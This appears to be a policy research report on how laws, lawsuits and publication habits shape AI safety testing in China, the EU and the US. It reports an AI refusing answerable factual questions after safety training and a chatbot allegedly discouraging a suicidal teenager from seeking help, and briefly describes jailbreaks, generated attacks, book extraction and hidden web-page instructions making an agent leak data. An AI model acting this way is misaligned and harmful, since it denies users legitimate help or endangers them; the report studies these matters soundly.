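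OpenAI appealed the ruling, and a case summary, *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, lists the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court. Wyczik objects in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the judges stretched the meaning of reproduction by treating incidental memorisation as infringement. London's High Court had taken nearly the opposite view a week before the Munich ruling. It held that the weights of Stability AI's image generator contain learned patterns and no copies of Getty Images' photographs, according to The Decoder's *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*.

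The Munich court went further on 31 July 2026, in GEMA's case against the American music generator Suno. n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026) lists "Atemlos", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young" among the songs. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also discards some detail but still counts as a copy. They also applied American fair-use law to the training done in the United States and found against Suno, which had bypassed YouTube's download restrictions to collect the songs.

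The EU's Court of Justice may soon settle part of the argument in *Like Company v Google*, in which a Hungarian publisher complains that the Gemini chatbot reproduced its articles. Advocate General Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026. According to the court's press release, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), he considers training generally lawful under the text and data mining exception. That view would help OpenAI in its appeal, but he also advises the judges not to decide whether training is lawful, because nothing shows that Google trained on these articles. His opinion is not binding, and the court has not yet ruled. *Comment of the European Copyright Society* (Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues, 2026) had urged the court to be cautious with such an awkward test case.

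Szpunar's main argument concerns articles that Gemini looks up on the web while answering. He would allow a chatbot to repeat the facts in an article, but it may infringe the publisher's rights if it reuses the wording so recognisably that readers no longer need the original. The provider would be liable if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it lacks credible and effective countermeasures.

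Memorisation tests can't measure this, because a chatbot can copy an article it has just retrieved without having memorised it. Developers would need to compare each answer with the pages the chatbot retrieved, and ask readers whether they would still open the article. If the judges follow Szpunar, European research on copying may shift its focus from memorisation to retrieval.

### Fair use and settlements in the United States

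In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled in favour of developers on training with books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to settle for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of nearly half a million books. The settlement gives other companies a strong reason to record where their books came from, but much less reason to measure memorisation, because the liability came from the piracy.

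The *Bartz* judge assumed that the models held compressed copies of the authors' works. This didn't affect the outcome, because the authors did not claim that any infringing output had reached users, and Anthropic had software to block such output. Two months later, Ahmed and colleagues began extracting whole books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Their results suggest that another court should ask for evidence of how well a filter works before relying on it. They don't show that the judge was wrong, because ordinary users would not have put that much effort into extracting a book.

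Taylor Wessing explains that memorisation mattered in *Kadrey* only as possible evidence of harm to the market for the books. The plaintiffs lost largely because they offered no real proof of such harm. Cooper and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B had memorised most of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, by Ta-Nehisi Coates, another of the plaintiffs. This need not contradict the evidence that Llama would not produce more than 50 words, because a model could correctly continue thousands of separate 38-word passages without ever reciting 51 words in a row.

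Some lawsuits have directly affected safeguards. In January 2025, Anthropic promised in court to keep its existing protections against reproducing song lyrics while music publishers pursued their case against it, and to apply them to new models. The promise gives the publishers a reason to keep testing whether Anthropic's models reproduce lyrics.

### China: lawful data and Ultraman

Article 7 of China's Interim Measures requires developers to use training data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property. The February 2024 document that preceded the national standard also required companies to put someone in charge of intellectual property, check for infringement risks before training, and leave out data in which they found a problem. The official test covers copying only lightly, with a minimum of 20 questions on intellectual property.

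Chinese copyright cases about generative AI have mostly involved images. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for offering an image generator that produced pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero. The court awarded 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and told the company to take measures, such as keyword filters, to stop ordinary prompts from producing the character. It refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data because the company had not trained the model. In a second Ultraman case, a Hangzhou court held a platform liable for add-on models that its users had uploaded, and an appeal court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

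A company can comply with the Guangzhou order by testing a list of ordinary prompts and checking the images they produce. It doesn't need to know what the model's weights contain, so such rulings create little demand for the kind of research that GEMA's victory encourages.

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 49 per cent of Paulo Coelho's novel *The Alchemist*, compared with 6 per cent for Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B and 4 per cent for an early DeepSeek model. This gap is poor evidence that Chinese law works, because Cooper and colleagues tested books in English and don't know exactly what the Chinese developers trained on. They attribute such differences to training choices, and one of the most important is how often a text appears in the data.

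### Courts that read papers, and papers that read lawsuits

Judges have used memorisation research both for and against AI developers. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich court cited research showing that models can contain their training data and that people can extract it. The same court heard similar academic evidence in the Suno case. In 2024, the American judge in the Copilot case rejected one of the programmers' claims partly because a study they had cited found that Copilot rarely reproduced memorised code in ordinary use.

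The lawsuits have changed the research as well. Emanuilov and Margoni's *Forget Me Not* examines memorised source code because of the Copilot litigation. Cooper and colleagues include books from the *Kadrey* complaint in their sample, and Lemley, a lawyer on the team, represented Meta in that case until January 2025. More importantly, the team designed a new way of measuring memorisation because a court has to decide whether a developer copied a particular book. Earlier studies reported average rates across a whole dataset, which is enough for comparing models but not for deciding that question.

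This is stronger evidence of steering than a shared list of categories would be. Without copyright law, researchers would still have studied memorisation for privacy reasons, but they would have had little reason to calculate how much of *Sandman Slim* is in Llama. The results could make some lawsuits harder to bring. American authors usually sue as a class, which requires them to show that they share the same injury. Cooper and colleagues argue that claims about memorisation don't fit class actions, because one author's book may be almost entirely in the weights and another's not at all. If judges agree, authors may have to test their books and sue individually.

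## What AI developers in each region publish about harmful content

For most harms, outsiders depend on what developers choose to publish, though authors can test whether a model reproduces their books. American companies usually publish system cards. Chinese companies and Mistral tend to publish technical reports on how they trained a model, some of which include a section on safety.

### Six developers compared

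In the table below, "number" means that a document gives a separate score for a harm. "Test" means that a test included the harm, but the document reports only a broader score. "Policy only" means that the document defines the harm but doesn't report how a released chatbot handles it. "Nothing" means that the document has no section or named category for the harm.

For OpenAI, the table uses the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). For Google, it uses the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) for dangerous capabilities, along with the Gemini 3 Pro model card. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* refers readers to that earlier card for safety policies. Alibaba's main report on its Qwen3 chatbots, from May 2025, has no safety tests, so the table uses the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025), which describes a filter model.

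| Document | Political content | Sexual content | Copyright | Self-harm | Weapons and cyberattack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Nothing | Number | Nothing | Number | Number |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Nothing | Test | Nothing | Test | Number |
| DeepSeek, R1 safety report, September 2025 | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |
| Moonshot, Kimi K2, July 2025 | Test | Test | Test | Test | Test |
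| Alibaba, Qwen3Guard, October 2025 | Policy only | Policy only | Policy only | Policy only | Policy only |
| Mistral, Magistral, June 2025 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

All six companies have released newer models since, so the table is a better guide to their publishing habits than to their current chatbots.

DeepSeek and Moonshot covered more of these harms than the two American companies did. They did this with general collections of harmful requests from abroad. Moonshot used Promptfoo, an American tool that generates attacks in ready-made categories such as political opinions, copyright violations and chemical weapons. Moonshot then reported one pass rate for each large group of categories, so readers can't tell how Kimi K2 handled any single harm.

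A "nothing" in the table is weak evidence that a company didn't test for the harm. OpenAI, for example, published its political bias test as a separate article, so anyone who read only its system cards would miss it. Anthropic includes its political scores in its system cards.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the EU's AI Act requires, also contains some information on copyright. It names an Irish company as the model's provider. The European Commission's template for these summaries covers how a developer respects copyright opt-outs and keeps illegal material out of its training data, but not how often the finished model reproduces song lyrics.

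### Dangerous capabilities get the most space

The American documents are most detailed on weapons and cyberattack, and report two kinds of test. Capability tests measure what a model could do if nothing stopped it. In one of OpenAI's, GPT-6 Astra wrote working attacks for up to 31.5 per cent of a set of recently disclosed software flaws. Refusal tests measure whether the model declines. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that Astra and its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the biology requests they should have refused and allowed 95.3 per cent of the harmless ones. DeepSeek's and Moonshot's reports include only refusal tests in this area, which do not measure how much damage a model could do once someone has removed its safeguards.

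OpenAI moved its assessment of dangerous capabilities from section 10 in the Astra card to second place in the later *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), ahead of ordinary harmful content. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the new card rates GPT-6.2 Astra as the first OpenAI release to meet the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. It requires nothing comparable for sexual content or copied lyrics. The law could widen the gap between how much developers publish about catastrophic risk and how much they publish about these other subjects, but OpenAI and Google were publishing dangerous-capability tests well before the law.

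American companies publish to different standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that Meta's model card for Llama 4 mentions expert-designed tests of whether the model could help people carry out attacks with certain weapons, but gives no details of the method. Fortune reported in 2025 that Google planned a fuller safety report only "once per model family", and that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because the company did not consider it a frontier model.

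### A score can rise while violations increase

A separate score for one type of harmful content can still mislead. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives two measures for sexual content. The first is the share of answers that did not break OpenAI's policy in difficult conversations, which were chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.948, compared with 0.944 for GPT-5.5.

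For the second measure, OpenAI took real conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model rewrite the last answer, and used automatic labels to estimate how often it would break the rules. The estimated rate for sexual content rose from 0.05 to 0.07 per cent, although the score on difficult conversations had improved. On a service that gives a billion answers a day, that increase would mean 200,000 more violations daily.

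The two results are compatible, since a model can get better at hard cases and slightly worse at common ones. The result on common cases is more useful for estimating how much prohibited material people will see, and the result on hard cases for checking whether the model has overcome known weaknesses. Both were measured without the filters that OpenAI adds in its products.

Scores from different companies are even harder to compare. OpenAI counts violations of its own policy, which is stricter for users it believes are under 18, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro model card reports how much safety scores changed from the previous model. If two companies' models gave the same answers, the company with the more permissive policy on erotica could get a better score.

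### DeepSeek's safety evaluation of R1

DeepSeek's first paper on R1, in January 2025, contained little about safety, but it did include an estimate of how safety training affected R1's score on Chinese SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge in Chinese. R1 scored 63.7 per cent, and DeepSeek estimated that it would have scored over 70 per cent without the training, which had made it refuse some questions. DeepSeek did not say which questions R1 refused, but they were about facts, so the training evidently made it refuse some that it could have answered correctly.

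The full safety report appeared in September 2025 with the version of the paper in *Nature*. DeepSeek added safety information in response to the reviewers, according to the journal's news team. No Chinese or foreign regulator is known to have done as much as the journal to get this evaluation published.

DeepSeek ran R1 on six public benchmarks from outside mainland China. It also wrote its own test of 1,120 questions, half in Chinese and half in English. The questions cover 28 subcategories in four groups: discrimination, illegal behaviour, harmful behaviour, and moral and ethical problems. Unlike the official Chinese list, DeepSeek's test has no group for socialist core values.

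R1's safety depended heavily on a separate filter in DeepSeek's own service. The service first searches each conversation for risky keywords, then passes any matches to another DeepSeek model for review. DeepSeek published the instructions for that second model but not the keywords. On HarmBench, an American benchmark of harmful requests, the results were:

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| R1 with DeepSeek's filter | 89.3 |
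| OpenAI's o1 | 84.0 |
| GPT-4o | 72.7 |
| R1 without the filter, final answers only | 58.0 |
| R1 without the filter, including its written reasoning | 35.0 |

DeepSeek said R1 was weak on requests for copyrighted material such as song lyrics. But only a quarter of HarmBench's standard text prompts concern copyright, so they can account for at most 25 of the 65 points R1 lost. The difference between the last two rows shows that R1 often wrote harmful material in its reasoning even when its final answer was acceptable.

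The filter mattered even more against deliberate attacks. When DeepSeek added known jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safety training) to its own questions, R1's share of unsafe answers without the filter rose from about 25 to 86 per cent. With the filter, it fell from 8.5 to 4.3 per cent because the system blocked most of the attacks.

DeepSeek's report usefully gives R1's safety scores both with and without its filter. A foreign company that runs its own copy of R1 doesn't get the filter, so the lower scores apply to it. The report is much less informative about the censorship that Naseh and colleagues measured, because its tests check for harmful content such as bomb-making instructions, and a stock answer about Taiwan would pass.

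### Whose list does Qwen3Guard carry?

Alibaba released Qwen3Guard, a filter for harmful content that anyone can use and that covers 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba Cloud helped draft the official Chinese test, so the company knew the 31 risks in it, but the filter uses nine categories: violence, non-violent crime, sexual content, personal information, self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright and jailbreaks.

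The political category covers only deliberate falsehoods about history, public figures or what governments have done, and only if they are "demonstrably untrue" and could deceive the public or cause harm. Its name suggests Chinese content rules, but its definition doesn't mention subversion, separatism or the national image. Under this definition, a true statement about the Tiananmen crackdown would be safe, and so would an opinion that Taiwan is a country. Meta's Llama Guard 3 has a narrower category for false claims about how elections work.

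Qwen3Guard groups all nine of the Chinese standard's entries on discrimination with insults and harassment under "unethical acts", and it has no category for unfair competition or trade secrets. Its list of harms is closer to those of American filters than to the Chinese standard.

*TWGuard* (2026), a study of filters for Taiwan, found that Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of which concerned politics. Many were general remarks about public figures, made without harmful intent. The sample is small, and the researchers' own Taiwanese annotators decided what counted as safe. The researchers also used the filter's strict setting, which makes such errors more likely. Still, the high share of political prompts among the errors suggests that the written definition doesn't fully explain how the filter behaves.

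The reason may be how Alibaba labelled the training data. Most labels were decided by a vote among versions of Qwen, with a small set of human labels as a reference. If those models already treated Chinese politics as risky, the filter could have learned to do the same from their labels, without anyone writing it into the policy. The *Qwen3Guard* report does not test this explanation.

Alibaba's Qwen3Guard allows for disagreement by labeling some texts "controversial", which users can choose to treat as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The team trained stricter and more permissive versions of the filter by varying the share of safe examples, then applied the label to texts on which the versions disagreed. The label therefore identifies texts that are borderline for models trained on Alibaba's labels. A question about Taiwan that both versions confidently flag counts as unsafe, even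 if it is an ordinary question in Taipei.

Alibaba's published results overstate how well its filters will work for most users, because they combine scores from two modes. Its largest filter averages 90.0 on seven English tests of user requests, compared with 87.0 for the best rival, but that average uses the better mode's score on each test. With either mode used throughout, the average is about 86, slightly below the rival's.

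*SingGuard* (2026) defines politics more broadly than some other recent filters. Its political category includes advocating the overthrow of a political system, inciting illegal protests, "nihilistic" accounts of sensitive historical events and insulting political leaders. Much of this resembles the official Chinese list and goes far beyond false information.

DeepSeek and Moonshot report results on foreign lists of harms, and Alibaba wrote a shorter list of its own. The evidence so far suggests that Chinese developers don't simply export the official list. But restrictions learned for the domestic market can remain in the models, so a foreign customer learns little about political restrictions from a Chinese product's published categories and has to test the product.

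### What only regulators see

In China, companies file documents, including self-assessments, with the authorities, who publish only the names of the services that pass. The law requires companies to test chatbots offered to the mainland public on political content. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba all offer such chatbots, so they must have run these tests, but their published reports include little or nothing about them.

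In the EU, providers that follow the code of practice give the AI Office a detailed report on each model that poses systemic risk. They have to publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove trade secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. They give the Office other technical documentation on request, and officials must keep confidential information secret. Mistral signed the code, so the AI Office may know much more about Mistral's testing than the company's customers do.

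American companies also withhold a good deal. OpenAI calls the safeguards section of its GPT-6 Sol and Luna card a public summary of an internal report, which also contains details that could help attackers. It is reasonable to withhold those details for that reason, but outsiders can't check whether the same reason explains everything the company left out.

This secrecy distorts any comparison based on published reports, because

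share of developers seen to test = share that test × share of those that publish

If ten Chinese developers all tested for political content and one published its results, while four of ten American developers tested for it and three published, counting published reports would suggest that 10 per cent of developers in China and 30 per cent in the United States test for it. The true figures would be 100 and 40 per cent.

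The gap between what companies test and what they publish is probably largest for political content in China, where the law requires testing but gives companies no obvious reason to publish the results. It is probably smaller for dangerous capabilities in the United States, where the leading companies test extensively and must now publish a summary by law. The table at the start of this section therefore can't show that American companies care more about weapons than Chinese companies do, or that Chinese companies care less about politics than their censorship suggests.

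### Self-harm, emotional reliance and the threat of lawsuits

No US federal law sets a content test for chatbots, but families can sue. Ars Technica's *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people* describes a suit against OpenAI by the parents of Adam Raine, who killed himself at 16 in April 2025 after using ChatGPT extensively. They allege that the chatbot discouraged him from seeking his family's help, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of the messages for self-harm without intervening. According to Digital Watch's *Stronger safeguards arrive with OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 release*, OpenAI denies responsibility and says ChatGPT encouraged him to seek help.

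| Date | Lawsuits and state actions | OpenAI's research and tests |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | | GPT-4 card includes advice on self-harm among the model's risks |
| August 2024 | | GPT-4o card discusses emotional reliance |
| October 2024 | A mother sues Character.AI, a rival company, over her son's suicide | |
| March 2025 | | Studies with MIT on emotional use of ChatGPT |
| Early August 2025 | | OpenAI describes scoring guides for long conversations, written with physicians; GPT-5 card promises better benchmarks |
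| 26 August 2025 | The Raines sue OpenAI | |
| 5 September 2025 | Attorneys general of California and Delaware write to OpenAI about safety | |
| 13 October 2025 | California enacts a law on companion chatbots | |
| 27 October 2025 | | First scores for emotional reliance and mental health |
| 6 November 2025 | Seven more suits against OpenAI | |
| 12 November 2025 | | GPT-5.1 card includes both tests |

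OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the first scores for emotional reliance and mental health, two months after the Raines sued the company. It compares the 15 August version of ChatGPT's default model with the 3 October update, which OpenAI had worked on with more than 170 mental health experts. OpenAI reports that the share of acceptable answers rose from 0.507 to 0.976 for emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 for mental health. On an existing test of conversations about suicidal intent, the share rose much less, from 0.874 to 0.933.

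The gains are large partly because OpenAI created the two new test sets for the launch of the updated model, so developers could not have used them as a target when building the August version. The August version's low scores don't mean that it mishandled half or more of all such conversations.

OpenAI began this research before the Raines sued. It had already studied emotional use with MIT, worked with physicians on ways to score long conversations, and promised better benchmarks. The suit could still have sped up the work or led OpenAI to publish the scores. Concern about liability could also have motivated OpenAI before the suit, because the case against Character.AI had already shown that parents might sue. Adam Raine's death and reports of other users in distress could have prompted both the litigation and the tests.

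The California law probably did not prompt the first tests. OpenAI had updated the model ten days before the governor signed the law, which took effect only in January 2026. The law requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people sue over violations, so it may help keep such tests in use.

In December 2025 Anthropic also published test results on conversations about suicide and self-harm. It had not been the target of the suits described here, so a company did not have to be in court to publish such tests. Anthropic may have feared being sued next, or it may have wanted to study a problem the industry was discussing.

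Publishing the tests has not led to steady improvement. OpenAI later added simulated conversations in which a difficult user reacts to the model's answers. In the GPT-5.6 card, the share of acceptable messages about self-harm was 0.904 for GPT-5.1, 0.977 for GPT-5.4 and 0.856 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model of July 2026. For emotional reliance, the shares were 0.857, 0.985 and 0.953. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in both. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), a card from October, has a section on another test, MentalHealthBench.

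The lawsuits may eventually provide better evidence than the dates, because plaintiffs can demand internal documents that could show when OpenAI's staff proposed these tests and whether its lawyers were involved.

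## Do publications follow the rules?

Lawsuits may eventually reveal why a company started a test, but university researchers normally publish their work, so it should be easier to see what they study and when they began. The ideal evidence would be a count of safety papers by region, type of harm and year, starting before the first content rules. No review found so far provides one. Some reviews count papers by country and others by harm, but combining these counts doesn't show how many papers each country published on each harm. For example, if 60 of 100 papers are American and 40 are Chinese, and 50 concern political content, the number of Chinese papers on political content could be anything from 0 to 40.

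*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) has a table for news articles in six countries, so somebody could build the missing one for research publications. The share of articles on malicious uses of AI ranged from 31 per cent in the United States to 39 per cent in Australia. China was not among the six, and researchers may have different interests from journalists.

### What the reviews counted

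The largest dataset comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), whose *AI safety* counts safety articles by their authors' countries. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviews the datasets that researchers use to test language models or make them safer. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) examines which languages safety papers study, and *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) counts papers by type of harm. For *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, collected Chinese papers on the risks of the most capable models.

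| Review | Sample | Period | Method | Counts by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETO | About 56,000 articles in English | 2019–2024 | Machine-learning classifier | Country |
| Röttger and colleagues | 144 open text datasets | June 2018 to December 2024 | Coding by hand | Purpose, language, organisation |
| Yong and colleagues | Nearly 300 papers from language-technology conferences | 2020–2024 | Coding by hand | Language, safety topic |
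| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Papers at leading AI conferences, about 18,000 in 2025 | 2022–2025 | Keyword search of titles and abstracts | Harm |
| *The State of AI Safety in China* | About 130 papers and preprints | April 2023 to May 2024 | Selection by Concordia AI's staff | Research direction |

These reviews define safety very differently. ETO includes almost anything related to AI safety or security, while Concordia AI left out many papers on smaller models. The Chinese term for AI safety, 人工智能安全, also covers security, such as protecting a model from theft, so two people could count the same Chinese papers and get very different totals.

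Even two editions of the same count can be hard to compare. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, of which 30 per cent, or roughly 13,500, had American authors. The later edition has only 11,829 American articles for 2019 to 2024, although American output was growing. ETO's data or classifier must have changed between the two editions, so the fall in the American share from 30 to 21 per cent may not be real.

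### Did research change after the rules?

The number of safety datasets rose sharply before most of the rules could have had any effect. Röttger and colleagues counted 17 new datasets in 2022, 43 in 2023 and 59 in 2024. They link the growth to ChatGPT, which came out in November 2022. China's Interim Measures followed in July 2023 and the EU's AI Act in 2024.

Research on bias is older still. Of the 25 datasets published from 2018 to 2021, 14 dealt with demographic bias, and 13 of those covered gender. Rules on generative AI can't have encouraged this work, though older discrimination law may have.

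ETO's figures allow a rough comparison between countries with different rules:

| Country | Safety articles, 2019–2024 | Growth over the period |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 11,829 | 66% |
| China | 6,772 | 365% |
| Germany | 2,588 | 139% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 119% |
| India | 2,327 | 1,481% |
| France | 1,159 | 109% |

China's safety research grew rapidly, which would fit the idea that its pre-release test created demand for such work, but India's output grew four times as fast without a comparable test. Both countries also started from a low level. According to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research*, an earlier Georgetown study found that safety made up 5 per cent of American AI papers and 1 per cent of Chinese ones between 2017 and 2021. Growth in Britain, which is outside the EU, was between that of France and Germany. However, the data end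 only months after the AI Act came into force, so this comparison is not a serious test of the law.

The harms that researchers study most changed little between 2022 and 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard found about 600 safety papers at the leading conferences in 2022 and more than 2,000 in 2025, but safety's share of all papers rose only from 9 to 12 per cent. False information and discrimination remained the main subjects, ahead of malicious uses and harmful content. During these years the three governments issued very different rules, and the United States reversed some of its own.

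This stability is weaker evidence against steering than it looks. The review has no separate category for political speech, so it would not show a rise in Chinese work on subversion. Its category for false information includes ordinary factual mistakes, which developers want to reduce for commercial reasons. The review also doesn't separate countries, so opposite changes in China and the United States could cancel each other out.

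The review provides a baseline for judging the effect of China's 2026 rule on emotional dependence. Only ten of the 18,000 papers from 2025 concerned threats to users' mental health or ability to think. Two of these were about addiction, and none was about losing skills through reliance on AI. If such papers later increase mainly among Chinese teams, that would be stronger evidence of the rule's effect than an increase everywhere.

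### Reasons given and categories borrowed

Individual papers and tests offer better evidence than totals, because researchers sometimes explain why they chose a subject. The main cases are:

| Rule | Did the research follow the rule? | Link between them | Other likely causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's list of 31 risks | Yes, for benchmarks that cover all 31 | CHiSafetyBench credits the list; CHILLGuard's labels match it | Spread of Chinese chatbots |
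| EU AI Act | Yes, for COMPL-AI | The team started from the Act's text | Interest in comparing models |
| The four risks in the EU's code | No, companies tested for them first | Similar names for the risks | Earlier safety research |
| US order on ideological neutrality | Partly; Anthropic had an earlier version of its test | Prompt pairs in Anthropic's test and later in the purchasing memo | Google's trouble with Gemini |
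| Copyright law | Yes, for tests of individual books | Books by authors who sued Meta are in the sample | Research on privacy |
| Biden's order on harm to workers | No sign of it in 16 company policies | None | Not applicable |

Publications are most closely linked to rules where researchers had something specific to work with, such as a numbered list, an article of a law, or the title of a book in a lawsuit. Biden's order and the EU's explainability requirements were much harder to turn into tests.

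Including a risk on an official list does not guarantee that researchers will study it. ChineseSafe and Libra, for example, both omit commercial risks. Researchers who don't need to file a product can leave out the parts of the list that interest them least.

Counting the papers that cite a rule would be misleading, because it would miss uncredited borrowing like CHILLGuard's and include papers that mention a law in the introduction only to show that their subject is important.

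Chalkidis and Søgaard put legal compliance first among five likely reasons for the field's priorities, and argue that companies concentrate on risks that could get them fined or excluded from a market. The other reasons are commercial interest, how easy a harm is to identify, how quickly researchers can publish on it, and industry's influence over universities. They acknowledge that the list is "heavily based on our perception". The hypotheses are reasonable, but they did not test which of the five matters most.

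*Regulating AI* (2026) compares how often reports by US state AI committees mention each risk with how often research sources do. The comparison can identify risks that only one side discusses. It can't show whether researchers followed politicians or politicians followed the research, because that would require dates and the paper compares overall percentages.

### Other explanations

The effects of language are hard to separate from those of law. Of the 144 datasets that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 113 were only in English and ten only in Chinese. Yong and colleagues found that even widely used languages other than English get little attention, and that the gap is growing. A Chinese-language dataset may cover different subjects because of Chinese law, or because its developers know which insults and rumours are common in Chinese. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026)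 criticises earlier reviews, including that of Yong and colleagues, for lacking formal rules on which papers to include.

English-language counts probably understate the effect of Chinese rules. ETO leaves out articles published only in Chinese. A team that has worked on the official test may prefer a Chinese journal because the companies that need its results are in China. Röttger and colleagues asked for suggestions on Twitter and Reddit, which the authorities block in mainland China. They also followed references between papers, but this favours datasets that other researchers already cite.

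Access to models explains much of the timing of dataset releases. There were nine datasets before 2021, and the number began to rise after OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020. Language models, usually a version of GPT-3.5, also generated all the questions in 21 of the 102 datasets released in 2023 and 2024. Researchers in any country who generate questions with an American model may adopt the standard of harm reflected in its output.

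Academic habits also strongly influence what researchers publish. The share of new datasets that reused older material rose from 23 per cent in 2023 to 58 per cent in 2024. Each reuse can carry over an old category without anyone deciding that it still matters. Röttger and colleagues also counted 13 datasets since August 2023 designed to defeat a model's safety training, a subject that became popular although no rule specifically required it.

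Chinese researchers follow the same practices, as Libra's translated questions and DeepSeek's use of foreign benchmarks show. They do so partly because a team can compare its model with others only if it uses the same test. The need for shared tests limits the influence of Chinese rules on published research, even when the team's company has to pass the official test.

Funding is harder to assess. The US National Science Foundation's cancellation of grants is the clearest case of a government changing what researchers could study, but it concerned one subject in one country. Röttger and colleagues report where dataset developers worked, not who funded them, so a university laboratory with a grant from a technology company would count as academic. Teams with only academic or non-profit members produced 48 per cent of the datasets, teams from industry alone produced 21 per cent, and mixed teams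 produced the rest.

Public incidents can prompt research faster than formal standards do. In early 2026, OpenClaw, a program that lets AI agents act on a user's computer, became popular in China. In March the national computer emergency response centre warned that hidden instructions on web pages could make OpenClaw leak data, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, an issue of Concordia AI's newsletter. The issue also describes a security framework from Tsinghua University and the company Ant Group, and an audit tool from the Beijing AI Safety Institute. China was still drafting its standards for agents, so the researchers can't have been responding to a finished standard. Official warnings may have encouraged them, but the program's popularity was already a sufficient reason for the work.

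*China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that a standards body then published a 90-page report that maps 11 threats from agents and proposes eight standards. In this case, much of the research came before the standards, so a count that started from them would wrongly credit them with work that helped lead to them.

### Whose paper is it?

Suppose a paper has three authors in Beijing and one in California. ETO counts it once for China and once for the United States, so the country totals can add up to more than the number of papers. A common alternative is to divide the credit:

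country's share of a paper = authors working in that country / all authors

China would then get three quarters of the paper and the United States one quarter. This fixes the double counting, but it doesn't show which country's rules mattered. The Californian may have chosen the subject, or the team may have wanted a test for a product sold in Singapore.

Company names are also an unreliable guide to where research was done. Concordia AI lists ByteDance's responsible AI team as one of 11 key Chinese research groups, but leaves it off a map of Chinese laboratories because researchers in the United States did the relevant work. Their papers are poor evidence of how Chinese law affects researchers working in China. Concordia AI also includes Microsoft Research Asia among the Chinese groups, while ETO lists Microsoft as an American company.

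Rankings of organisations can also reflect who compiled them. Röttger and colleagues found that 16 of the 20 most productive organisations were American. One of the other four was Bocconi University in Milan, with 11 datasets, where three of the review's four authors work. They were likely to know about their colleagues' datasets, whereas a laboratory in Shanghai might not have heard of the review.

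A better study of whether rules steer research would record where the team did the work, who paid for it, which language the paper's test uses, and where the tested product is sold. The place of sale matters most for China's pre-release test, which applies to services offered to the mainland public regardless of who wrote the paper.

### Do content rules draw effort away from severe risks?

Critics of China's approach can argue that the official test dictates how a safety team spends its limited time. The company has to write questions about harming the national image but not about biological weapons or loss of control, so engineers who work on the first have less time for the others.

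There is some evidence that Chinese institutions have given severe risks a low priority. In 2024 Concordia AI found that industry associations' safety projects dealt mainly with content and data security. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, a large state-affiliated think tank later ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it thought the risk unlikely in the near term. *AI Safety in China #23* reports that new guidelines on AI emergencies mentioned risks from the most advanced models only briefly. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* says that none of the Chinese companies that signed the safety commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, though compliance was patchy in other countries too.

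People can also confuse the two goals. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that China's idea of safe AI differs fundamentally from the Western one. Human Rights in China's *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) cites research finding that China's technical standards for generative AI increasingly include political requirements. If officials and companies use "safety" to mean political control, a government can announce more spending on safety without funding any work on weapons risks or loss of control.

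This evidence doesn't prove that the content rules caused the neglect. Safety made up only 1 per cent of Chinese AI research between 2017 and 2021, before the Interim Measures existed. The think tank's stated reason for its ranking had nothing to do with content. Without censorship, companies might have spent the same money on faster models.

The publication counts are also evidence against the strongest version of the argument. Concordia AI found an average of six Chinese papers a month on frontier risks (those from the most capable models) in the seven months from April 2023, and nearly 15 a month in the following six months. The Interim Measures took effect in August 2023, so the monthly average more than doubled as companies were preparing for the new test. The research might have grown faster without the test, but content rules did not stop it.

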